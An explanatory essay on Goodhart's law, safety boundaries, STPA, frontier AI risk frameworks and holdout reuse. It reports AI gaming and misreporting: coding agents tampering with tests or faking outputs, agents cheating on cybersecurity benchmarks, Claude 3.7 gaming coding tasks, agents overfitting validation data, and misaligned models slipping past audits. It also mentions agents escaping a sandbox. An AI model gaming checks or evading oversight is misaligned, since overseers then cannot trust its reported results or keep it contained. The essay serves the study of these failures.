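The objection is therefore correct, but a boundary can work with a less accurate measurement than a metric needs. Because a metric has to rank all the options, an error in either direction can change which one comes first. A boundary check can err towards rejecting harmless options, with some loss of usefulness, as long as it catches the harmful ones. Burnat and Davidson's repair errs this way by assuming that every variant is as bad as the worst-scoring one in its class.

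A system can always raise its score by inflating its metric, but fooling a boundary check helps only if something beyond the boundary would raise the score. Optimisation therefore puts little pressure on a boundary that rarely blocks a higher score.

Sometimes the designer can remove the ability to cross the boundary instead of checking for violations. If the agent has no permission to change other teams' files, nobody has to judge its intentions or inspect each deletion. The boundary then depends on the permission system, which can also fail, as a sandbox did when OpenAI's agents escaped from it in July 2026.

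Some boundaries concern consequences that the system has to predict. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends Skalse and colleagues' theorem to such predictions. If every stochastic policy is available, any world model that ranks policies differently from reality will rank some policy above a better one, unless all policies have the same value in the model or in reality.

The paper also calculates how far ahead a system can plan while keeping these mistakes small. Suppose each step does between 0 and 1 units of harm, and the designer wants to rule out cases where one policy is worse by more than one unit in the model but the other is worse by more than one unit in reality. If the model's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than 0.01, the designer can rule out such cases for an effective planning horizon of up to 11 steps. Reducing the maximum error to 0.0001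 extends the horizon to 101 steps. Designers can therefore rely more on a predicted boundary when the consequences follow soon after the action.

### The nearest permitted harm

A boundary can hold and still leave a bad result, because the optimiser will use whatever the rule allows. In the cosine example, the best permitted choice does exactly as much harm as the limit allows. In the audit, the platform uses its whole budget of 0.20. A designer who sets the limit at the highest level of harm people can tolerate should expect that level of harm, and any measurement error could push the result past it.

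The optimiser may also move the harm somewhere the boundary doesn't cover. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, the metric includes revenue and engagement quality but leaves out content diversity and community well-being. The next table shows the outcome the optimiser reaches if the designer sets minimum levels for the two omitted attributes.

| Minimum well-being | Minimum diversity | Final metric | Final goal |
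|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |

Protecting only well-being improves the result, but the optimiser still reduces diversity to zero. Setting a minimum of 5 for both well-being and diversity produces the best possible outcome, even though the metric still includes neither. Higher minimums make the result worse by taking resources from revenue and engagement.

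The nearest permitted harm is therefore a reason to look for missing boundaries and leave a margin for error, but not to do without boundaries, because the bad metric does more damage without them in every row of this example. However, setting the right levels required knowing the whole goal, and a designer who knew that could have used it as the metric. In practice, designers are more likely to know a level of well-being below which the result would be unacceptable, which would give them something like the second row.

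### Specifying the right property exactly

*Why Agent Foundations?*, a post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that designers can avoid Goodhart failures by specifying the right property exactly. Suppose engineers worry that a device leaks its internal signals by radio. They design it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the internal ones, but an adversary still extracts information.

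This can happen because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. For example, if the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the radio signal is its square, the correlation is zero, but the radio signal still reveals whether the internal signal was 0.

The engineers should have required zero mutual information. The mutual information of two signals is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. It is zero only if neither signal carries any information about the other, so an adversary who has only the radio signal can't learn anything about the other signal, however clever they are. Wentworth calls a formulation that withstands this kind of pressure a "True Name".

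A commenter objects that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. For example, two unrelated coins might both land heads, heads, tails and look related. Another commenter replies that engineers can build a thick enough lead wall and accept a small tolerance, at least if no intelligent adversary is looking for the remaining signal.

Wentworth answers that small errors do little harm if they are small everywhere. If M and G never differ by more than 0.1 for any option, the option with the highest M is at most 0.2 worse than the best one, because the metric can overstate the first by at most 0.1 and understate the second by at most 0.1. Serious failures require a metric that is accurate for familiar options and badly wrong for others, as in extremal Goodhart.

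A different comment shows that a property can be exact and still be too narrow. Suppose a device has a secret key of one bit. Its power use is a random bit, and its radio signal is 1 if the key and the power use differ and 0 if they match. Neither the power use nor the radio signal reveals anything about the key on its own, but anyone who observes both can work it out. The engineers needed zero mutual information between the key and everything an adversary can observe, taken together. To guarantee that, they needed to know what an adversary can observe.

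Manipulation invariance likewise holds for every strategy the platform could choose once the auditor has fixed the classes, but no theorem can establish that two posts really do equal harm. Wentworth hopes for exact formulations of much broader concepts, including human values, and acknowledges that finding them is a rare skill. Boundaries are easier to formulate exactly, because an engineer can often define one thing that must not happen, such as a leak of the key, without being able to define everything a good device should do.

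## Fixing boundaries before mitigations and metrics

Some design procedures set the boundary first, although a designer could set it at any time, including after seeing how well each system scores. In these procedures, the designer decides what must never happen, then chooses mitigations (measures that keep the system inside the boundary or reduce the harm of crossing it), and then decides what to measure and reward.

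Several procedures follow this order, some more closely than others, but it has no established name or founding text. Thomas and Malmquist (2018) come close to it in a presentation on warning signs in aviation. They start with vulnerabilities, then examine the existing controls and the assumptions behind them, and only then develop indicators and plan how to respond to them. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, propose pass-or-fail conditions for releasing AI models. Developers would set these conditions before training and could not offset a failure with good scores elsewhere. Two other procedures are detailed enough to follow step by step.

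### STPA: working backwards from losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding out how a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone builds it. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it partly to deal with accidents in which no component fails. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Engineers knew that the landing sensors would give false signals when the spacecraft unfolded its legs, but nobody had programmed the software to ignore those signals. It treated them as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

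STPA has four steps, and the first sets the boundaries. Analysts ask everyone with a stake in the system what they value, then list the losses those people could not accept, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft. Next they list hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. A nuclear plant's engineers can't control the wind and may not control the distance to the nearest city, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes, so the escape is the hazard. A hazard must also be a state the system can avoid while still doing its job, so being in flight is not a hazard for an airline's aircraft, even though an aircraft in flight can crash.

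Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by inverting it. The hazard "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes the constraint "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards". Analysts can add a second constraint for when the first is violated, such as "if two aircraft get too close, the violation must be detected and a collision prevented". This constraint doesn't mention a collision avoidance system, because naming a solution this early could exclude a better one.

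Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. A controller can be a pilot, a program or a regulator. It receives feedback and gives commands based on an internal model of the situation, which may be wrong, as it was for the lander's software.

They then go through every command and ask when it would be unsafe. A command can cause a hazard in four ways:

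- the controller doesn't give it when it is needed
- the controller gives it when it shouldn't
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the command stops too soon or goes on too long.

Each answer becomes a requirement on the controller. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) provides templates for these requirements, such as "the controller must not give a certain command under a certain condition" or "the controller must give a certain command within a set number of seconds of an event". The lander's software needed both kinds of requirement, because it had to keep the engines on until touchdown and then shut them down immediately.

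The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not take effect. Analysts use the scenarios to design mitigations and tests. They can also derive leading indicators, which are measurable signs that an assumption behind the design is failing. Leveson and Thomas want a plan of action written in advance for each indicator, because people tend to explain away bad news. The metrics therefore come late, and analysts can trace each one to a loss.

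Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and finding more scenarios doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents. Others find STPA laborious. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 loss scenarios.

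Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried to reduce the work with a language model. They analysed a chatbot that recommends hiking trails and found 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50 and designed mitigations for three of those. Identifying hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost under $2.

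So designers can now list hazards easily, and the hard part is deciding which ones deserve a boundary. One of the 50 hazards is that the system does not personalise its recommendations effectively, which is a goal written in the negative. If designers turn every such item into a boundary, the boundaries will conflict and designers will have to trade them off, as they would with ordinary goals. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards, which helps avoid this.

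### Risk tolerance and paired thresholds

Leveson and Thomas distrust probabilities, which they think are often "wild guesses based on little real data". By contrast, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a probability. It adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power for companies that develop the most advanced AI models.

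The developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. One example is at most a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The US aviation regulator is much stricter, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

The developer cannot measure such a probability directly, so it translates the probability into thresholds for two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the mitigations work, such as how often users get the model to ignore its restrictions. The thresholds come in pairs, so if the risk indicator reaches one level, the control indicator must reach another. In a hypothetical example from Campos and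 colleagues, a model that scores 60 per cent on the hacking benchmark Cybench needs a certain level of security against theft, which is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent per year.

Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. Suppose a model without mitigations would have a 5 per cent chance per year of enabling some disaster, and the developer's tolerance is 1 per cent. The mitigations must then remove 80 per cent of the risk. If a stronger model would have a 20 per cent chance, they must remove 95 per cent. If the best available mitigations remove only 90 per cent, Campos and colleagues recommend pausing development until better ones exist.

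The developer chooses particular mitigations only after this. Campos and colleagues describe this as deciding "how much" before "how". They want most of the work done before the final training run, partly because robust security takes a long time to build and commercial pressure grows as a release date approaches.

The developer here decides how to measure mitigations before choosing them, so the order is not quite boundaries, mitigations, metrics. But these indicators show whether the boundary holds, and are separate from the score the developer is trying to raise, such as the share of coding tasks a model completes. In both procedures, the designer can decide what is unacceptable without mentioning that score, which is the part of the pattern relevant to Goodhart's law.

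The weakest step is translating the tolerance into thresholds. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods can't rigorously show that meeting a control threshold keeps the risk within the tolerance. The control indicator is also a proxy that a developer may be under pressure to improve. For example, if a model must resist 99 per cent of the attacks in a published collection, its developer could train it on those attacks, and it might be no safer against new ones.

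### Starting with the metric

Manheim's process for building metrics in organisations follows a different order. Designers study the system, identify the goals, decide which qualities the metric needs (such as low cost and fairness), brainstorm possible measures, plan how to use them, and arrange to review them later. They look for failures at the end of the planning step, by imagining that the metric has already gone wrong and trying to explain why. For the review step, they set a date for routine re-evaluation and list events that should trigger an earlier one.

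These steps don't include deciding what must never happen. The designers already have measures in mind when they look for mitigations, so they are likely to find the problems those measures suggest. An English hospital delayed follow-up eye appointments to meet its target for new patients. Designers who started with that target would have had to guess that managers would take the time from follow-ups. If they had started with losses instead, they would probably have listed patients going blind while waiting for any kind of appointment.

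Manheim's process does begin with goals and the people affected, and it includes asking what the measurements miss. A careful team could reach the same boundaries this way. Many of his examples are also about matters such as bonuses and academic promotion, where a bad metric is wasteful or unfair but seldom catastrophic, so a separate search for boundaries may not be worth the effort.

### The argument for the order

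The case for setting boundaries first rests on three premises:

1. A metric chosen first decides which mitigations appear to work.
2. Choosing among mitigations by that metric is itself optimisation.
3. A boundary fixed beforehand is not bent by the results.

If these claims are all true, a designer who starts with the metric will tend to keep whatever gaming it rewards, unlike one who starts with a boundary.

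In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests, cheating raised the pass rate by 15.4 percentage points. A safeguard that blocked every cheat and changed nothing else would remove that gain, so a developer who judged safeguards only by the pass rate would reject it. A developer who also measured cheating would see that the safeguard had eliminated it. Premise 1 is therefore true of a performance score used alone, but not of metrics in general.

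Leveson and Thomas claim more broadly that teams who assess safety only after finishing a design end up fudging the numbers, often unconsciously, by counting whatever gives a favourable figure and leaving out things that are hard to measure, such as flaws in management. The claim is plausible but rests mainly on professional experience.

Premise 2 follows from the arithmetic of regressional Goodhart. Suppose a team tries 20 combinations of prompts and safeguards for a coding agent. The rate of honest solutions varies between combinations with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the extra passes from tampering vary independently with a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the combination with the highest pass rate will be about 9.3 points above average, and about 6 of those points will come from tampering, although nobody trained the agent to tamper. With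 only two combinations, the higher-scoring one would gain less than 2 points from tampering. The premise therefore matters much more to a team that tries many options.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful, because people can rewrite a boundary when they dislike its consequences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at the AI company xAI. A draft of xAI's safety framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. This doesn't prove that the results caused the change, but outsiders could notice it only because xAI had published the thresholds first. A boundary that is fixed and published beforehand is therefore at least harder to change unnoticed.

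The order also matters less than the argument suggests if the designer is disciplined. The same limit on cheating excludes the same systems whether the designer sets it before or after seeing the scores. Setting it early helps because nobody yet knows which product it will exclude, so nobody has a reason to argue for a limit that lets that product through.

### A coding agent, from boundary to metric

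A hypothetical company is choosing between two setups for a coding agent, each consisting of a model, its instructions and its tools. The company scores each setup by the share of tasks on which the agent's code passes the tests. Some passes are false because the agent tampered with the tests or their results.

| | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 92% | 80% |
| Share of passes due to tampering | 20% | 1% |
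| Tasks really solved | 73.6% | 79.2% |

The company would choose setup A if it looked only at the score, although setup B solves more tasks.

Suppose the company starts with losses instead. The loss is that customers run software that doesn't work. The hazard is that the company accepts code that has not passed its tests, and the constraint is that it must accept only code that has passed the original, unaltered tests. (A simpler rule that the agent may never edit a test would be a mistake, because sometimes the customer wants a faulty test fixed.)

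Both setups break this rule, so the company also has to say how many violations it can tolerate. It decides that tampering may account for at most 2 per cent of accepted passes. Only setup B is under this limit. The limit should depend on how much damage the faulty code could do, and 2 per cent would be far too high for software that controls a medical device.

To apply the limit, the company has to detect tampering. It could keep a copy of the tests on a machine the agent can't reach, and run all the finished code there. If code passed originally but fails on the clean machine, someone investigates. In 1,000 passes from setup B, this would find about 10 cases, enough to say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1.7 per cent. The clean machine would miss code that cheats by simply returning the expected outputs, because that code passes the original tests too. To catch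 it, the company needs new tests with different inputs.

An AI judge that reads the agent's work could look for every kind of tampering, but it would be less accurate. The judges that Belenky and colleagues tested caught 62 per cent of cheating runs and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest ones. At those rates, a judge would flag 16.4 per cent of setup A's passes and 5.6 per cent of setup B's, so both would seem to break the limit. The company can correct for the judge's errors by subtracting 5 from each figure and dividing by 0.57, which recovers the true rates of 20 and 1 per cent. This is enough to show that setup A breaks the limit, but with 1,000 passes the margin of error for setup B is about 2.5 percentage points either way, which is too wide to show that it meets the limit.

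The company then looks for mitigations. The test program gives an unsafe command when it accepts code after the agent has altered the tests, which the agent can do because it has write access to their folder. The mitigation is to accept results only from the clean machine. If the agents can't solve any of the tasks where they tampered with the tests, the pass rates fall to 73.6 and 79.2 per cent, and the score now favours setup B.

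But agents may also cheat on tasks they could have solved. If they can solve half of the tasks on which they used to tamper, setup A will reach 82.8 per cent and setup B 79.6. A company that had rejected setup A for breaking the limit would then have lost the better option. The company should therefore apply the boundary to each setup with its mitigations in place. An STPA constraint allows this, since it describes a condition of the whole system and leaves open how to achieve it. Setup A is still a reason for caution, because an agent inclined to tamper may find a route that the clean machine doesn't block.

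Last, the company chooses its metric, which is the share of tasks on which the code, run on the clean machine, passes both the original tests and some tests the agent has never seen. It knew to include the unseen tests only because it had first worked out which kind of cheating the clean machine would miss.

It also keeps measuring tampering and plans to stop accepting the agent's code if the rate goes above 2 per cent in any month. Leveson and Thomas suggest that an independent group may need to be responsible for such checks, rather than managers under pressure to deliver.

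### When the right boundary isn't known in advance

The company in the example already knew that coding agents tamper with tests, but real developers often learn about a problem only by measuring. This is a serious objection to setting boundaries first. In an example from Campos and colleagues, an analysis of biological risk assumes that a model can help with a weapon only through what it learned in training. The analysis becomes outdated once models can read very long documents, because a user can then supply the missing knowledge. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to have testers probe each model without a fixed list of dangers, and to revise the thresholds if the testers find something new.

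This is consistent with the argument for fixing boundaries first, because measuring a system is different from selecting by the result. A developer can run any number of exploratory tests before setting boundaries, as long as it doesn't then pick whichever system did best on them. Only the metrics used to choose between systems, or to set rewards in training, have to come after the boundaries.

Setting a boundary early protects it from later pressure, but the boundary can still be wrong or serve the people who set it. In STPA, managers can choose which losses to prevent, and they may include damage to the company's reputation. A company could therefore set firm boundaries against embarrassing itself and none against harming people who are not its customers. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set risk tolerances through a democratic process, and that developers should set their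 own only while no regulator does so.

A limit can also turn into a target. Manheim relays an example from aviation, where regulators limit crews' duty hours. Once airlines had to record those hours, they tried to keep crews as close to the limit as possible. He thinks crews may now be more overworked than before, though he gives no figures. In the coding example, staff who once treated any tampering as a fault might come to see 2 per cent as normal.

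Finally, fixed boundaries go out of date. A threshold of 60 per cent on a hacking benchmark is set for a model with certain tools, and better tools can make the same model more dangerous. The threshold also stops separating dangerous models from the rest if every new model exceeds it.

### Revising a boundary without bending it

Boundaries therefore sometimes have to change, and both procedures allow it. Leveson and Thomas write that the hazards "need not be set in stone". The risk is that someone revises a boundary because a product has just failed to meet it.

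Several rules can reduce this risk. Leveson and Thomas recommend writing down the assumptions behind a design and checking them, so that a failed assumption can trigger a review, rather than a disappointing score. Manheim's fixed review dates have a similar effect. Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish a log of changes and the reasons for them, because otherwise outsiders can't tell learning from backsliding.

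A stricter rule would let a designer tighten a boundary at any time but loosen it only for systems that nobody has tested yet. If setup B turned out to tamper in 3 per cent of its passes, the company could raise its limit to 4 per cent for the next setup, but not for setup B. This rule would sometimes delay a good product because of a badly chosen limit. Such a delay seems acceptable where a breach could do serious harm, but probably not for a tool that only formats code.

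### Testing and correcting instead

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a rival approach for AI systems at about the level of human experts. The developer trains a model and audits it in several different ways for signs of misalignment, meaning that it pursues aims the developer did not intend. If an audit finds any, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier point in training, changes something and tries again. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release.

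The case for this approach is that nobody understands AI training well enough to predict whether an attempt will succeed, but detecting a failure seems feasible. Anthropic gives a small example from its own work. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found that the model was gaming coding tasks, and partly fixed this by changing the training, without needing a full theory of why it happened.

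Anthropic acknowledges that every repetition puts some selection pressure on the audits. To illustrate how much this might matter, suppose every attempt produces a misaligned model, each audit misses 20 per cent of such models, and the audits fail independently. The table gives the chance that at least one misaligned model passes every audit.

| Attempts | Three audits | Six audits |
|---|---|---|
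| 1 | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 55% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 6% |

This roughly agrees with Anthropic's estimate that a developer with excellent versions of all the proposed audits might repeat the process thousands of times, while a developer with only two or three audits could fail after a handful of attempts. But independence between audits is a strong assumption. If 5 per cent of misaligned models can evade every audit for the same reason, the chance that one gets through in ten attempts is at least 40 per cent, however many audits there are.

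The two approaches disagree most about what should count as a failure. Anthropic expects many warning signs to be ambiguous and says decisions about them must account for what competitors and regulators are doing. This leaves room for a developer under pressure to accept a result it would have rejected a year earlier. The developer could avoid this by deciding before the first audit which results would block a release and how many attempts it will allow. Neither decision requires a theory of alignment, so a developer can combine repeated testing with a fixed boundary. Testing and correcting is most useful for failures that nobody could have listed in advance, provided they show up before they do irreversible harm.

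### What AI companies have committed to

Companies that develop advanced AI already publish safety frameworks that are supposed to contain such boundaries. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on the proposal by Campos and colleagues. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

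The frameworks did poorly on the steps that matter most for the order:

| Part of the framework | Result |
|---|---|
| Defining a risk tolerance | Every company scored below 25% |
| Numerical thresholds for risk | Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | No company scored above 10% |
| Showing that paired thresholds keep risk within the tolerance | No company scored above 50% |
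| Commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short | The best four scored 50% |

No company stated how likely a harm of a given severity would have to be before it was unacceptable. xAI referred to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI to thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but neither gave a probability. Without one, nobody can work out how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI set one of the few numerical thresholds, for AI that improves itself. It applies if progress equivalent to a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this continues for several months.

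Both papers come from the organisation SaferAI, so these scores measure how closely companies follow SaferAI's own proposal. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. The assessment covers only the written frameworks, so a company could be more or less careful in practice. The low scores are better evidence that outsiders can't check these boundaries than that the companies have none.

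Some boundaries also depend on competitors. Anthropic's framework at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. Google DeepMind's revised framework also allowed it to weigh its risks against those of competitors. If several companies reason this way, one company lowering its standard can lead the others to lower theirs.

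Companies have also loosened their commitments. Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is much harder to check. In February 2026, after the assessment period had ended, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It published extensive reasons, which meets the demand for an explanation, but the commitment still did not hold.

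The law is starting to make these documents matter more. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. This encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. The European Union's code of practice addresses this problem more directly by requiring signatories to submit frameworks that meet criteria they did not write.

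## Keeping a metric informative once it is a target

Once a designer has fixed the boundaries and chosen the mitigations, the last step is to choose a metric that stays informative when people optimise it. Manheim lists several techniques for this without matching them to the four variants of Goodhart's law, but how each one works suggests where it can help.

| Technique | Helps mainly against | Main cost |
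|---|---|---|
| Imagining in advance how people could game the metric | Causal, adversarial | Designers' time |
| Keeping the metric secret | Adversarial | Less feedback, and people may find it unfair |
| Randomising it | Adversarial | Luck affects individual scores |
| Choosing or weighting measures afterwards | Adversarial | Late feedback and room for favouritism |
| Combining several measures | Regressional, and extremal if one measure leaves something out | Harder to understand |
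| Adding human judgement | Extremal, causal | Slow, and people can flatter the judge |
| Abandoning the metric | All four | Loses whatever the metric achieved |

### Looking for ways to game it

In Manheim's process, designers imagine that a metric has already failed, which lets them check whether each way of raising the score would also advance the goal. Suppose a school plans to judge teachers by their hours in the classroom. Designers would probably foresee that teachers would spend less time planning lessons. They could then require planning hours as well, but Manheim warns that such requirements take away teachers' freedom to choose the activities that help most. The exercise takes little effort and doesn't make the metric less fair, but it misses any way of gaming the metric that the designers don't foresee.

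### Secrecy, randomness and late choices

Suppose a course covers ten topics and the exam tests three. If the teacher announces the three topics, a student can learn only those and get full marks while knowing 30 per cent of the course. If the teacher draws the topics at random and keeps them secret, a student who learns only three topics scores 30 per cent on average, which matches how much of the course they know.

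The drawback is that luck now affects marks. Among students who know exactly five of the ten topics, one in 12 will get full marks and one in 12 will get nothing. The teacher has replaced an error that students could exploit with one that they can't. The remaining error is an example of regressional Goodhart, and a longer exam would reduce it.

Keeping a metric secret works only if people understand the goal. Students can't prepare for an exam if they don't know its subject. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because people can often infer the metric from who gets rewarded, and officials who know it may leak it. Manheim therefore thinks secret metrics work best when designers use them once and then replace them, as schools do with exam questions. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise for organisations that train a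 shared model without pooling their data. The platform publishes some scores as feedback and keeps other tests private.

None of this helps against extremal Goodhart. In the earlier chatbot example, a developer who picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers will usually get the poor one that the reward model overrates, even if the chatbot has no information about the reward model.

A designer can also wait until people have acted and then decide which measures count, leaving out any that people gamed. But if one candidate leads on teaching and another on research, whoever sets the weights afterwards decides who wins. Manheim suggests announcing the procedure and the full list of measures beforehand, allowing only changes to the weights, and giving the decision to an uninvolved third party. People still get feedback late, which makes it less effective.

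Fixing a boundary early stops the designer from bending it to suit a product. The designer can still choose the metric late, which stops the people being measured from preparing for it. The designer can get some of both benefits by publishing a random procedure in advance and using it to draw the metric's weights at the end.

### How repeated use wears out a hidden measure

A hidden measure can also leak through the scores it produces. Machine learning researchers usually set aside some data, called a holdout, for a single check of a model after training. In practice they check the model, change it and check again, so it gradually comes to fit chance patterns in the holdout.

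Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how quickly this can happen. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each and set half aside as the holdout. Each record got one of two labels with equal probability, so no classifier can predict the labels of new records more than half the time. A simulated analyst then looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, by at least one standard deviation, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. This classifier correctly labelled more than 63 per cent of the holdout.

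About 500 of the 10,000 useless attributes (5 per cent) pass the analyst's check by luck. On the holdout, each has an average correlation of about 0.015 in the helpful direction. Together, the 500 add up to 7.6, compared with random variation of about 22, which is enough to get 63 per cent right.

Regressional Goodhart also affects a holdout used as a second measure. Estimating with it works only while its errors are independent of the selection, and each use of the holdout makes them less independent.

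### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that limits how much the analyst learns from each check. It compares the model's result on the training data with its result on the holdout, and returns the training result unless the two differ by more than a slightly random threshold. In that case, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning results when the budget runs out.

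Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points. If a model scores 80 per cent in training and 78 on the holdout, the analyst sees 80 and learns only that the two results are close. If the holdout score is 70 instead, the analyst sees a figure near 70. This makes the results for sound models a little less accurate, but the analyst can use the holdout for much longer.

The amount of holdout data needed grows with about the square root of the budget, which is the number of times the analyst can overfit and be corrected. For a fixed budget, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so going from a thousand questions to a million at most roughly doubles the data needed.

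In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy estimate of 63 per cent. When the researchers gave 20 of the attributes a real connection with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, the researchers used looser settings than their proof requires, so the experiment supports the method but does not show that the guarantee is practical.

### The Ladder

Competition leaderboards have the same problem, because entrants can submit again and again and adjust to their scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose publishing a new score only when it is clearly better than the last. With error rates, where lower is better, the rule is as follows:

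1. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as 0.01, and starts with no best score.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser calculates its error rate on the hidden data.
3. If this is lower than the published best by more than η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old best again.

Suppose scores are published in steps of 0.01 and the best published error rate is 0.20. A submission with an error rate of 0.195 gets the reply 0.20, while one with 0.187 gets the reply 0.19, which becomes the new best. The published score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive, so entrants can't learn much about the hidden data.

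Suppose an entrant submits 1,000 lists of random yes-or-no answers to a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. An ordinary leaderboard reveals which lists did better than chance, so the entrant can keep those and take a majority vote on each answer. The combined list should score about 61 per cent, although it would be right only half the time on new data. The Ladder prevents this by showing a score only when it beats the entrant's previous best, which happens about seven times on average in 1,000 random submissions.

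With k submissions and n hidden examples, this attack can raise an ordinary leaderboard's error in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which hardly changes as submissions accumulate.

Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that doesn't require choosing a step size. A submission must beat the previous best by more than the standard error of the difference between them. They tested it on 1,785 real submissions to a competition on the website Kaggle, and the rankings barely changed. This suggests the Ladder does little harm to rankings, but the competition had little overfitting, so the test didn't show whether the Ladder prevents it.

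Overfitting of this kind seems to be fairly rare in ordinary research. Allouah and Duchi (2026) recount in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that researchers rebuilt image benchmarks with fresh data and found that most of the relative progress between models was real. A study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions also found little severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that people who respond only to clear improvements are already following something like the Ladder.

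AI agents can work with very little feedback too. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets. The agents that were told only whether each model beat the best so far did as well as or better than those that saw exact scores.

However, when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, 38 of 102 checkpoints had a validation result more than 10 per cent better than their result on untouched data. Training or optimising a system against a check can teach it to satisfy only the check.

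Bertran and colleagues detected these false gains by asking a fresh agent to rebuild each model from a very short description, without the validation data. Real improvements usually survived because a few words about the model's design were enough to reproduce them, while gains that depended on quirks of the validation data disappeared. The test caught every exploiting checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the others.

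The Ladder has other limits. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 analysis, finds that the amount of hidden data the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. The Ladder also protects only against luck in the choice of test items. Kouremetis found that agents could look up the answers to a cybersecurity test online, and a fresh set of equally searchable tasks would be just as easy to game.

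### Combining several measures

If a school's rating depends only on reading and arithmetic, the school has a reason to cut science, art and sport. Manheim points out that adding even a rough measure of the missing subjects, such as hours of art lessons, reduces that incentive. Averaging several measures of the same thing also cancels some of their noise if their errors are independent.

But each new measure is something else to game, and people may no longer know what to focus on. Reporting many measures also makes a test set unreliable after fewer submissions. Far more submissions can be the best at something when there are ten tasks and any weighting of them counts than when there is a single score, and each of those submissions reveals a little about the hidden data. Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, the data needed for k submissions grows with log k if the number of criteria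 is fixed, but with √k once the number of criteria reaches about log k.

They also attacked copies of four language model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions. The attacker's final entry was a false winner if it came first on the reused data but not on fresh data. On average, this happened in 49 per cent of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, and in 95 per cent when it also revealed the task scores of each submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. Ordinary developers don't submit thousands of random combinations, so these figures show what is possible, not what usually happens.

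### Several independent checks

Measures can also work as checks, where a claim passes only if every check accepts it. If check k catches a false claim with probability s_k, it misses the claim with probability 1 − s_k. For K independent checks, the chance that a false claim escapes all of them is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_K)

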